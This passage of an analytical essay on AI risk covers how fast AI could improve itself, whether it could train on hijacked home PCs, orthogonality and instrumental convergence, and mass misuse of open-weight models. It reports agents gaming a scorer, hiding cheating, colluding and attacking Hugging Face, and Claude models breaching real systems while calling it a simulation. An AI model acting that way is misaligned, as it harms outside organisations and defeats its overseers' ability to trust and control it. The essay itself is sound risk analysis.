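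Davidson also argues that if software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Davidson points out that for ten years, as the largest models have grown, companies have been able to run fewer and fewer experiments close to that size, yet progress hasn't slowed. This counts against the objection that the experiments that matter are the ones close in size to the largest models. It is also a good argument against Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, published a few months later. If σ were zero, fewer experiments should have slowed progress, no matter how many people the companies hired.

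His own estimate of σ, from about 0.83 to 1, is less well supported. It rests mainly on his judgement, after talking to researchers, that a maximum speed-up below 10 is implausible. He gave a 10–40% chance that software efficiency could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R and D process* objects to both sides on more basic grounds, because the standard formula is static and the dispute is about a feedback loop that develops over time.

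Human work could be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that all have to get done, some of which only people can do at first. Better AI lets each chip do more research and leaves fewer tasks for people. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually hold up the research. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so it can show when AI labour could replace human labour but not whether there would be enough chips.

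### What AI companies have measured

By 2026 AI was speeding up parts of AI research. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They also compared Claude's choices at decision points in research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by its internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

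In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. Claude led 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Even if that 26% had taken no time, and the rest had taken as long as before, research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. This fits Anthropic's other finding from September, that there had been no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI.

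Nearly all these figures come from companies that sell the models, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings in its index. Lines of code are also a poor measure of research, since a team can write eight times as much code and learn little more. Researchers surveyed for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, a safety and testing report, thought the model made them about four times as productive. Technical workers in a METR survey put the effect of AI at 1.4 to 2 times. An earlier METR experiment found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, which is a reason for caution about such answers.

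Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom work at METR, combined some of this evidence into a test for a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up without any growth in chips or staff. They multiply three quantities:

- the return to research, meaning how much efficiency grows when research effort grows;
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable;
- how much capability grows when efficiency grows.

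If the product is greater than 1, each round of improvement produces a larger one. They set the first quantity at 1, as above. For the third, they used the relationship between training computing and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives 6.5. The second must then be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. For one company, this means that a model scoring one point higher on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

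To see how close companies are to the threshold, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave no speed-up at the start of this period and a fourfold one at the end. That is an increase of about 9% per point, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold speed-up. A twofold speed-up, at the top of METR's survey range, would mean only 4% per point.

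This is reasonable evidence that no self-sustaining acceleration was under way, but it depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, as one of the estimates listed by Cunningham and colleagues suggests, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to between 7% and 8%, and the 9% would be enough. Against that, they think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. But they also expect the return per point to keep rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over the past two years could therefore miss a recent change.

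The writer Ramez Naam reads the evidence more sceptically. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, published in September 2026, he argued that performance on OpenAI's real research tasks had stayed flat. Cunningham and colleagues note that system cards also show uneven abilities. Models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they mostly fail at complex debugging.

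Forecasts vary just as widely. In a 2025 METR study, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in *effective compute*, which combines computing power with software efficiency, would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave 8%. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. His forecast is compatible with those in the study, because a system could build its successor without making progress three times as fast.

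### A spurt in a few abilities

Progress could pass the threshold for a while and then fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI can improve only one of the two processes involved in training a model. If the two cost the same at first, making one free only doubles overall efficiency. Similarly, AlphaEvolve sped up one operation in Gemini's training, but this barely shortened the training as a whole. The room for improvement can also be small. If code already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, no rewrite can make it more than twice as fast.

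An acceleration could also be limited to a few abilities. Optimising software requires skill at problems whose answers a computer can check, and the same skill helps with mathematics and programming. It doesn't obviously help with judging people, running a business or carrying out a plan when the feedback takes months. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think an acceleration in "narrow" abilities is more likely in the near term than one in "broad" abilities. This might produce a system that is superhuman at designing algorithms but still poor at much of what it would need to do to take over the world.

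That would be less reassuring if one of the algorithms let a model learn new skills from a few examples, as people do, because a narrow system could then be the last step before a general one. Cunningham and colleagues mention the possibility of such an algorithm, which closely resembles the discovery Byrnes expects.

### Thorstad's and Cegłowski's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that intelligence would have to grow at an accelerating rate for a long time, and that this is implausible given most of what we know about growth. Ideas get harder to find. The slowest part of a process usually limits how much the whole process can speed up. Physical resources are limited, and large increases in computing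 power have often brought much smaller improvements in performance.

Thorstad directs much of his case against David Chalmers, a philosopher who defended a version of Good's argument. Chalmers relied on a "proportionality thesis", the claim that an increase in a system's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The thesis is false if designing a slightly better mind becomes much harder at each step. Thorstad thinks Chalmers gave far too little evidence for it.

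In the model with *r*, diminishing returns prevent an explosion only if they are steep enough to bring *r* below 1. Computer chips are a standard example of ideas getting harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, which is about four doublings of effort. Density doubled roughly 20 times over the same decades, so *r* for chips was about 5. Despite these diminishing returns, each doubling would have come faster than the last if chips had been able to do the research themselves.

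Thorstad's point about performance is harder to answer. In the figures Cunningham and colleagues use, each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ten doublings would make the software about 1,000 times as efficient but add only about 45 points, a little under three times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. Nobody knows whether that would be enough for a system to outwit everyone trying to stop it. But the same hardware could then run about 1,000 times as many copies, so even if the gain in capability were too small for that, an intelligence explosion could produce the large population of copies expected from the slow route.

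In his talk *Superintelligence*, published on Idle Words, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski makes many objections to the argument, many of them jokes with a serious point. He complains that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to say what a machine would be increasing. He also compares self-improvement to brain surgery, where a surgeon can't find the part of her own brain that is good at surgery, operate on it, and repeat until she is the best surgeon in history. He points out that human minds develop over years of contact with the world and other people, which an isolated program would lack even if it thought very fast.

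The objection about definitions is a fair criticism of Good's paper but less of a problem for the newer models, which use measurable quantities such as research output per chip. The surgery comparison fails for software because a program, unlike the surgeon, can copy itself, change and test the copy, and delete it if the change was a mistake. The Darwin Gödel Machine already does this with the code around its model, so failed attempts don't harm the original.

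Cegłowski's point about contact with the world still applies. Software research is partly like AlphaZero's board games, since a computer can score many experiments automatically, but most work outside a computer is not like that. A system could become a much better programmer in a week, but it would have to wait to see how a factory, an army or a government reacts to it.

Cegłowski also warns against accepting a startling conclusion just because one can't immediately find the faulty premise. His warning is a good reason to be cautious about any single estimate of *r*, but it doesn't show that *r* is low.

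### Self-improvement on other people's computers

Demski expected that a human-level system would need other people's computers to become massively superhuman. Training a better successor on those computers is much harder than running copies on them, for two reasons.

Training a model takes much more memory than running it. During training, a computer usually has to store each parameter at high precision, along with the latest correction to it and running averages of earlier corrections. This commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, compared with half a byte to run a model at 4 bits. At 4 bits, a model with 27 billion parameters can run on one RTX 4090, but training all its parameters in the usual way takes 432 gigabytes, as much memory as 18 of those cards have.

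The other limit is the connection between machines. When many computers train one model, they normally share their corrections to it after every step. For the same model, at two bytes per parameter, that is at least 54 gigabytes per step. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would take six hours to send that much, so 100,000 steps would take 68 years. Data centres avoid this with links many thousands of times faster.

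A method called DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, reduces the traffic by having each group of machines train by itself for hundreds of steps before sharing its results. Sharing once every 500 steps would cut those 68 years of uploading to 50 days. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on computers across three continents. The training took roughly 6 × 10²² operations, the same as Byrnes's upper figure for 20 years of human experience.

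INTELLECT-1 shows that training doesn't have to happen in one building, but its contributors provided data-centre chips and wanted the project to succeed. A program using hijacked gaming PCs would have slower chips with less memory. Owners would switch the PCs off, and internet providers might notice the traffic. Cheap television boxes would be almost useless for training, since they struggle even to run a model.

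Some kinds of improvement suit scattered machines better. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the successful methods more likely. Most of the computing can go into the attempts, which separate machines can make without communicating with each other. Each machine only has to send back the text and a score. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way in 2025. A program could also improve its instructions and tools without training, or train a small set of extra weights on one machine. These changes mostly build on abilities the model already has.

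How much a million hijacked gaming PCs could do depends on the kind of mind the program has to train. If each had an RTX 4090 running at full speed, together they could do about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. At that rate, Byrnes's 6 × 10²² operations would take 12 minutes, and the 10³⁰ operations that Karnofsky assumed would take about 380 years. Poor connections between the PCs would make both training runs much slower, perhaps by a factor of a hundred, but the shorter one would still take less than a day.

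If Byrnes's guess of a further hundredfold saving is also right, one card could train such a mind in about three months, so the machines wouldn't have to work together. A million cards could try a million designs at once and exchange only the results. Without that saving, they could form 10,000 groups of a hundred cards, and each group would need about three months to try one design. If human-level AI needs a data centre instead, the fast route is most likely to begin in one, where the company already has the chips and the connections. A program there would gain little from home computers and would do better to persuade the company to give it a larger share of the chips.

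## Whether a capable mind would have harmful goals

A program that could copy itself a million times, or redesign itself until nobody could keep up, would harm people only if its goals led it to. A well-known thesis implies that we can infer very little about a mind's goals from how capable it is. This counts against the assumption, common in films, that a clever enough machine will turn on its makers, and also against some philosophers' hope that it would work out what is right and do it.

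### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named the thesis, described intelligence and final goals in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) as "orthogonal axes", meaning that each can vary independently of the other. An agent at almost any level of intelligence could therefore have almost any final goal, at least in principle.

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, not good judgement about what is worth wanting. AlphaZero shows how the same kind of skill can serve different goals. It learned chess from games in which a win counted as +1 and a loss as −1. If its programmers had swapped the two numbers, the same method would have produced a program as good at losing as AlphaZero is at winning.

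Bostrom himself gave stranger examples, such as a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on a beach, calculate the digits of pi or make as many paperclips as possible. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

One objection to the thesis that intelligence and goals can vary independently is that a very intelligent agent would learn what is right and so be moved to act well. The objection fails if David Hume was right that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. But the thesis can survive even if Hume was wrong, because a stronger desire might override the agent's moral knowledge, or the agent might plan brilliantly and lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher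 Derek Parfit, about a man who doesn't care at all about pain on future Tuesdays and would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on any other day. We might well call him irrational, but he could still be extremely good at getting what he wants.

Under the thesis, almost any goal can go with high intelligence, including the goal of looking after people. Accepting it removes one reason to expect a clever machine to be kind, but doesn't give a reason to expect it to be cruel. Bostrom noted that he was claiming only that these combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, not that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis, also by arguing that agents with such combinations could exist.

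The orthogonality thesis is not enough to support the premise about harmful goals, because the premise concerns what goals the software would have, or at least would probably have. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rightly objects that people defend the thesis as a claim about possibility and then use it as though it were about likelihood. Getting from the thesis to a danger requires further claims. Writers on AI risk usually add that many harmless goals would give an AI reasons to do harmful things, and that people would find it hard to specify the goals they really want.

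### How a harmless goal could lead to harm

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of almost any kind would have certain "basic drives", which he defined as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom thought the word "drive" was misleading, since most people file their tax returns because not filing would get in the way of nearly everything else they want, but nobody has a drive to do it. Bostrom's own version, the *instrumental convergence thesis*, holds that some means are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five such means.

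| Means | How it would help a program that wants only to calculate digits of pi |
|---|---|
| Survival | It can't calculate any digits after someone deletes it |
| Keeping its goal | If someone gives it another goal, it will stop calculating |
| Greater intelligence | It could find faster methods |
| Better technology | Faster chips would produce more digits from the same electricity |
| More resources | More computers could work on the problem |

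Such a program could have reason to harm people without hating them, because they might switch it off and they own the computers it could use. Bostrom argued that it would cooperate with people while it expected this to produce more digits, and would turn against them once it expected to produce more by getting rid of them. If he is right, years of good behaviour would be weak evidence of how it would act in a new situation.

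Modest goals may not avoid the problem. If an agent's only goal were to make exactly 32 paperclips, and checking its work carried no penalty, it could finish the job and then keep gathering more resources to recheck its count.

Bostrom pointed out that an agent with exact duplicates has little reason to protect any one of them, as long as others remain that share its goal. On widespread hardware, the easiest way for a program to protect its goal would be to keep spare copies of itself on other people's computers. In the replication tests, researchers had to tell the models to copy themselves, but instrumental convergence could give a program a reason to do it unprompted.

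Bostrom added that an agent may often find that trying to acquire resources isn't worth the effort if it has no easy way to get them, or if it competes with others as powerful as itself. This matters for the slow route, because a human-level program would have to get its computers from people as capable as it was. The argument is therefore strongest for a system already far ahead of everyone else, and weaker for copies at the level of a competent adult.

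The other addition, the difficulty of specifying goals, doesn't require such a lead. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls it the King Midas problem, after the king who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found he couldn't eat. Suppose the shopkeeper with the email agent tells it to reduce the number of complaints. It could help her improve her service, or it could hide the address customers complain to. She didn't forbid hiding the address because she would never have needed to tell a person not to.

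A language model is trained on so much human writing that it could probably infer what she meant. This makes a literal-minded misunderstanding less likely than it seemed when Bostrom was writing. Developers now start from a model of human text, which also weakens his suggestion that a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating pi, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. But a model can infer what someone wants without acting on it. If training rewarded the model for low complaint numbers, however it got them, it may have learned to pursue low complaint numbers.

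### Would a machine want to survive?

LeCun has long rejected the idea that intelligent machines would want to survive or dominate. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people have such drives because of evolution. In their view, intelligence doesn't produce these drives, and designers don't have to build them into machines.

Russell replied that nobody has to build in a wish to survive. A clever enough robot told to fetch coffee, he argued, will have a reason to stop people from switching it off first, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. LeCun answered that this reason disappears once the robot has delivered the coffee. He also thought engineers would have to be very foolish to give a powerful machine a single open-ended objective without adding others to protect people.

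LeCun is right that machines need not have a survival instinct, and Bostrom agrees, since he expects survival to matter to many AI systems only as a means to their goals. The dispute is over how strong a reason to survive those goals would create. A robot fetching coffee would have a weak reason, and if it gave some weight to its owner's wishes, it would let her switch it off. The reason would be stronger for an agent with a goal that takes years, such as making a business grow. LeCun's remedy depends on whoever sets the objective including the protective parts and getting them right. A company can test this before it releases a product. If a human-level model ran on ordinary computers, millions of owners would have to get it right, and some wouldn't try.

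### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accuse the argument of using one word in two senses. They set it out in three lines:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

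They think that both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" has a different meaning in each. To escape human control, a system would need *general* intelligence, which is like ours but greater. But the orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

They argue that using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout doesn't help. People with general intelligence can think about their goals and change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand might one day ask whether it was worth doing. If a superintelligence could do everything that people can, it could ask the same, so we couldn't assume that it could keep any goal, whatever it was. Purely instrumental intelligence avoids this problem, but it doesn't seem dangerous. AlphaZero plays chess far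 better than any person, but it only evaluates positions and moves on the board.

To become a danger, a game-playing program would have to think about the world outside the game and realise, for example, that it couldn't win if someone switched it off. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program that is supposed to be capable of some thoughts, such as that bribing its opponent would help it win, but incapable of others, such as that stabbing the opponent would hurt or that some things matter more than Go. They see no good reason why a mind that can have the first kind of thought should be unable to have the second.

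A defender of the argument can reply that the program could have every thought on both lists and still be dangerous. It need only be unmoved by them. A confidence trickster knows that his victim will suffer, and may understand that suffering better than most people do. The program would have to judge any change to its goal by some standard, and if its only standard was winning at Go, it would see caring less about winning as a mistake. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would judge a new utility function in the same way.

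Müller and Cannon consider whether a mind could have moral insight but no moral motivation. They answer that anyone who relies on this possibility must argue for it, because philosophers since Kant have held that really knowing what is right brings some motivation to do it. This is a fair point, but the opposite view needs an argument too. People who reflect on their goals already care about pain, fairness and what others think of them, and we don't know what reflection would do to a mind that started without any of these concerns. Ethical reflection might not protect us either. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligence might accept them.

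Their objection works well against the claim that the orthogonality thesis nearly proves danger, but it gives much less reason to expect that a capable system would be kind. They also grant that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. That is a large concession when the software runs on widespread hardware, because a malicious owner could cause such damage just by misusing it.

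### If we knew nothing about its desires

Instrumental convergence is supposed to allow predictions about an agent whose goals are unknown. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests this with decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and represents its desires by a function that assigns higher numbers to outcomes that satisfy them better. He picks this function at random, gives Sia a choice between *n* options, and asks whether any option has a better than 1/*n* chance of being the one a rational Sia would take.

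He first points out that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue, though people tend to conflate the two. A billion dollars would help most people with most of their aims, but few try to become billionaires, because of the effort and the risk of failure. Similarly, if Sia wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire advanced technology would only delay the delivery.

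Gallow finds that even if Sia's desires are random, rationality would bias it towards choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires as they are, and allow it more choices later. To illustrate the last of these, suppose one door leads to a single outcome, and another leads to a room where Sia can pick any of three. If Sia is equally likely to prefer any of the four outcomes, it will go through the second door three times out of four.

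Of the tendencies Gallow finds, only an agent's tendency to preserve its desires matches one of Bostrom's five. He finds no general tendency to pursue survival, greater intelligence, technology or resources, and concludes that the tendencies he did find support Bostrom's fears "at best weakly". Being switched off ends all of an agent's choices, and Gallow accepts that a preference for more choices may coincide with a preference for survival in particular decisions. But in an online discussion of a draft, *Instrumental Convergence*, he pointed out that plans for gaining power also tend to leave more to chance, which counts against them. He said he had no idea which tendency would be stronger in a given case.

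Others doubt even the part that Gallow accepts. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because it only requires the agent to take the means to goals it still has. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's case needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and doubts that the existing accounts support Bostrom's alarming conclusion.

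Gallow's results depend on picking desires at random, which no AI company does. He acknowledges that a system trained for a task might be more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the countless other things it could want, but sets this aside to give Bostrom's argument its best chance. Training could reduce the danger or increase it. A system trained to do what people want, including stopping when they ask, would have little reason to resist them, while one trained to finish long tasks whatever happens would have a reason to avoid interruption until it had finished. Reasoning about random desires can't show which kind of system companies are building, and Gallow himself calls for less speculation and more careful empirical work.

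### What OpenAI's agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate on its premises for six days. Their findings are in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions, including the reasoning each model wrote before acting.

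OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a practice program by using one particular weakness. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be attacked that way, so OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents an impossible task. Each agent was meant to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

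The agents with impossible tasks still tried to get a passing score. They quickly worked out the answers they were supposed to hand in, but believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such check. Some agents tried to find out how the scorer worked, some tried to make their records look honest, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, mostly to try to learn more about the scorer.

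The investigators had AI systems sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most agents had several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
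| Because another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The agents knew that nobody had authorised what they were doing. One reasoned that attacking an outside company was beyond the scope of its task, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already attacking. Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did, though one declined to take part and another continued the attack but avoided deleting or restarting the company's machines. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for some hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. At most six considered alerting a human, and none tried.

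Nobody had given the agents a malicious aim, so this is a real case of a fairly harmless goal, passing a test, leading to serious harm. It also fits part of the instrumental convergence thesis, because two-thirds of the agents in the table sought login details or infrastructure that might be useful for many purposes, often without a clear plan for how these would help.

The evidence about survival points the other way. The group's research often depended on agents willing to ruin their own chances, or end their own runs, so that others could learn something. Agents with little time left volunteered for experiments that might crash them, and others recruited them, sometimes pressuring them. One agent that still had a large budget concluded that its prospects were already close to zero and wrote, "Sacrifice rational." Another promised to take part, tried to put it off for two hours, and then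 appears to have gone through with it.

Agents with a strong drive to keep running probably wouldn't have behaved like this. The investigators also didn't count self-copying to other machines among the agents' motives. But the sacrifices fit Bostrom's remark about duplicates, since an agent can end its own run without abandoning its goal if hundreds of peers are working on the same problem. Some agents wrote up what they knew for their successors as their time ran out. A group like this could be hard to stop even if none of its members tried to avoid being switched off.

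Wijk and colleagues describe the investigation's weaknesses at length. The transcripts were so long that AI agents had to do most of the reading, and these agents ran on one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not have time to check the table of motives carefully. They also didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. And agents don't necessarily write down every reason they act on.

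One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot". A reader suggested that the problem might be simpler than it looked, because a system that tries very hard to complete a task will find communication, concealment and influence over the evaluator useful. That explanation is probably right, but the warning is still as serious, since warnings about instrumental convergence have always been about systems that do harm because they are trying hard to do something else.

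### Four incidents with Claude

Anthropic has published a similar assessment of its own models. It describes four incidents in which Claude got into real organisations' systems during security exercises. In each exercise, a single Claude model had to find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in August, in transcripts that the scan had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

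Claude Mythos 5 behaved most worryingly. It published a malicious package in a public software library, from which 15 outside systems installed it, and kept writing that all this was a simulation. In July Anthropic largely accepted such statements, saying that the models had attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise. Anthropic now thinks that Mythos 5 was interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

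Two tests support this. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident, without the preceding history, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic also restarted the model partway through the incident, with clearer signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then admitted more often that it might do real harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

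The other models behaved somewhat better. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company had the same name as the fictional target. It attacked much less often in reruns that contained hints that the attack was unauthorised. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real. This may have been luck, because it carried on in most reruns.

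Anthropic calls the two faults "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", by which it means a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. Anthropic was assessing its own products, though it has agreed to let METR investigate independently. When Anthropic simulated the situation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The improvement is encouraging, but 30% is still high for a widely used product, even if few users will ever put it in such a situation.

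The incidents at both companies are good evidence that current agents will sometimes pursue a task well past the point where a sensible person would stop, but poor evidence that agents want to survive or spread. The staged experiments in which models copied their weights to avoid replacement or retraining are more relevant to that question.

Even an agent with no wish to spread can be dangerous on widespread hardware if someone gives it a task that spreading would help with. Anthropic reports that its new monitoring would reliably have blocked the behaviour in these incidents, but someone who runs an open-weight model at home doesn't have to use any monitoring.

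### A million people with their own copies

Bostrom suggested that people could predict something about an AI's behaviour from who was building it and what they wanted it for. For a closed model, this means asking about one company, but everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can decide what it is for. They can type in a new goal, and can train the model further if it refuses. It then matters less whether the model would develop harmful goals by itself, because one of its owners could supply them.

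Suppose that a million people each have a copy of a human-level model, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of giving it a catastrophic aim, such as killing as many people as possible. The chance that a particular person doesn't do this is 0.999999. If they all decide independently, the chance of at least one attempt is

1 − 0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

On average there would be one attempt, though there might be none or several. The answer depends heavily on a figure that nobody knows.

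| Chance that one holder makes an attempt | Average number of attempts among a million holders | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1% |

One in a million may well be too low, at least if half-hearted attempts count. In April 2023, soon after the first popular software for running language models as agents came out, an anonymous user set up an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It looked up powerful weapons and posted threats on Twitter. The user was probably joking, and nothing came of it.

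Attempts can also fail, as ChaosGPT's did. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success among the million holders falls from 63% to about 1%. People with much better resources than one home computer have failed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money, but when it sprayed anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 it killed nobody, and its nerve gas attack on the city's subway two years later killed about a dozen people. However, such groups have mostly lacked competence, which a human-level model could provide.

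The holders would not act independently, because they read the same news, copy one another and use the same model. Suppose there is a 1% chance of some event, such as the publication of an easy recipe, that gives every holder a one-in-10,000 chance of making an attempt, and that otherwise nobody makes one. The average chance per holder is still one in a million, but the chance that at least one of a million holders makes an attempt is about 1%, compared with 63% if they acted independently. But if the event happens, about a hundred people make an attempt at around the same time, which could be much harder to deal with than one attempt.

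Nearly all the other owners of the AI would mean well. Their copies would do little to reduce the number of attempts to cause harm, but could greatly reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds, at least where defenders with equally capable AI can respond in time. However, most owners would be using their copies for work or games, so protection would depend on the few organisations that made defence their job.

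The defense would also have to keep working as the models that anyone can download get better. If the one-in-a-million figure applies to each year, there would be an average of ten attempts over ten years. To keep the chance of a catastrophe in that decade below 1%, defenders would have to hold each attempt's chance of success to about one in a thousand.
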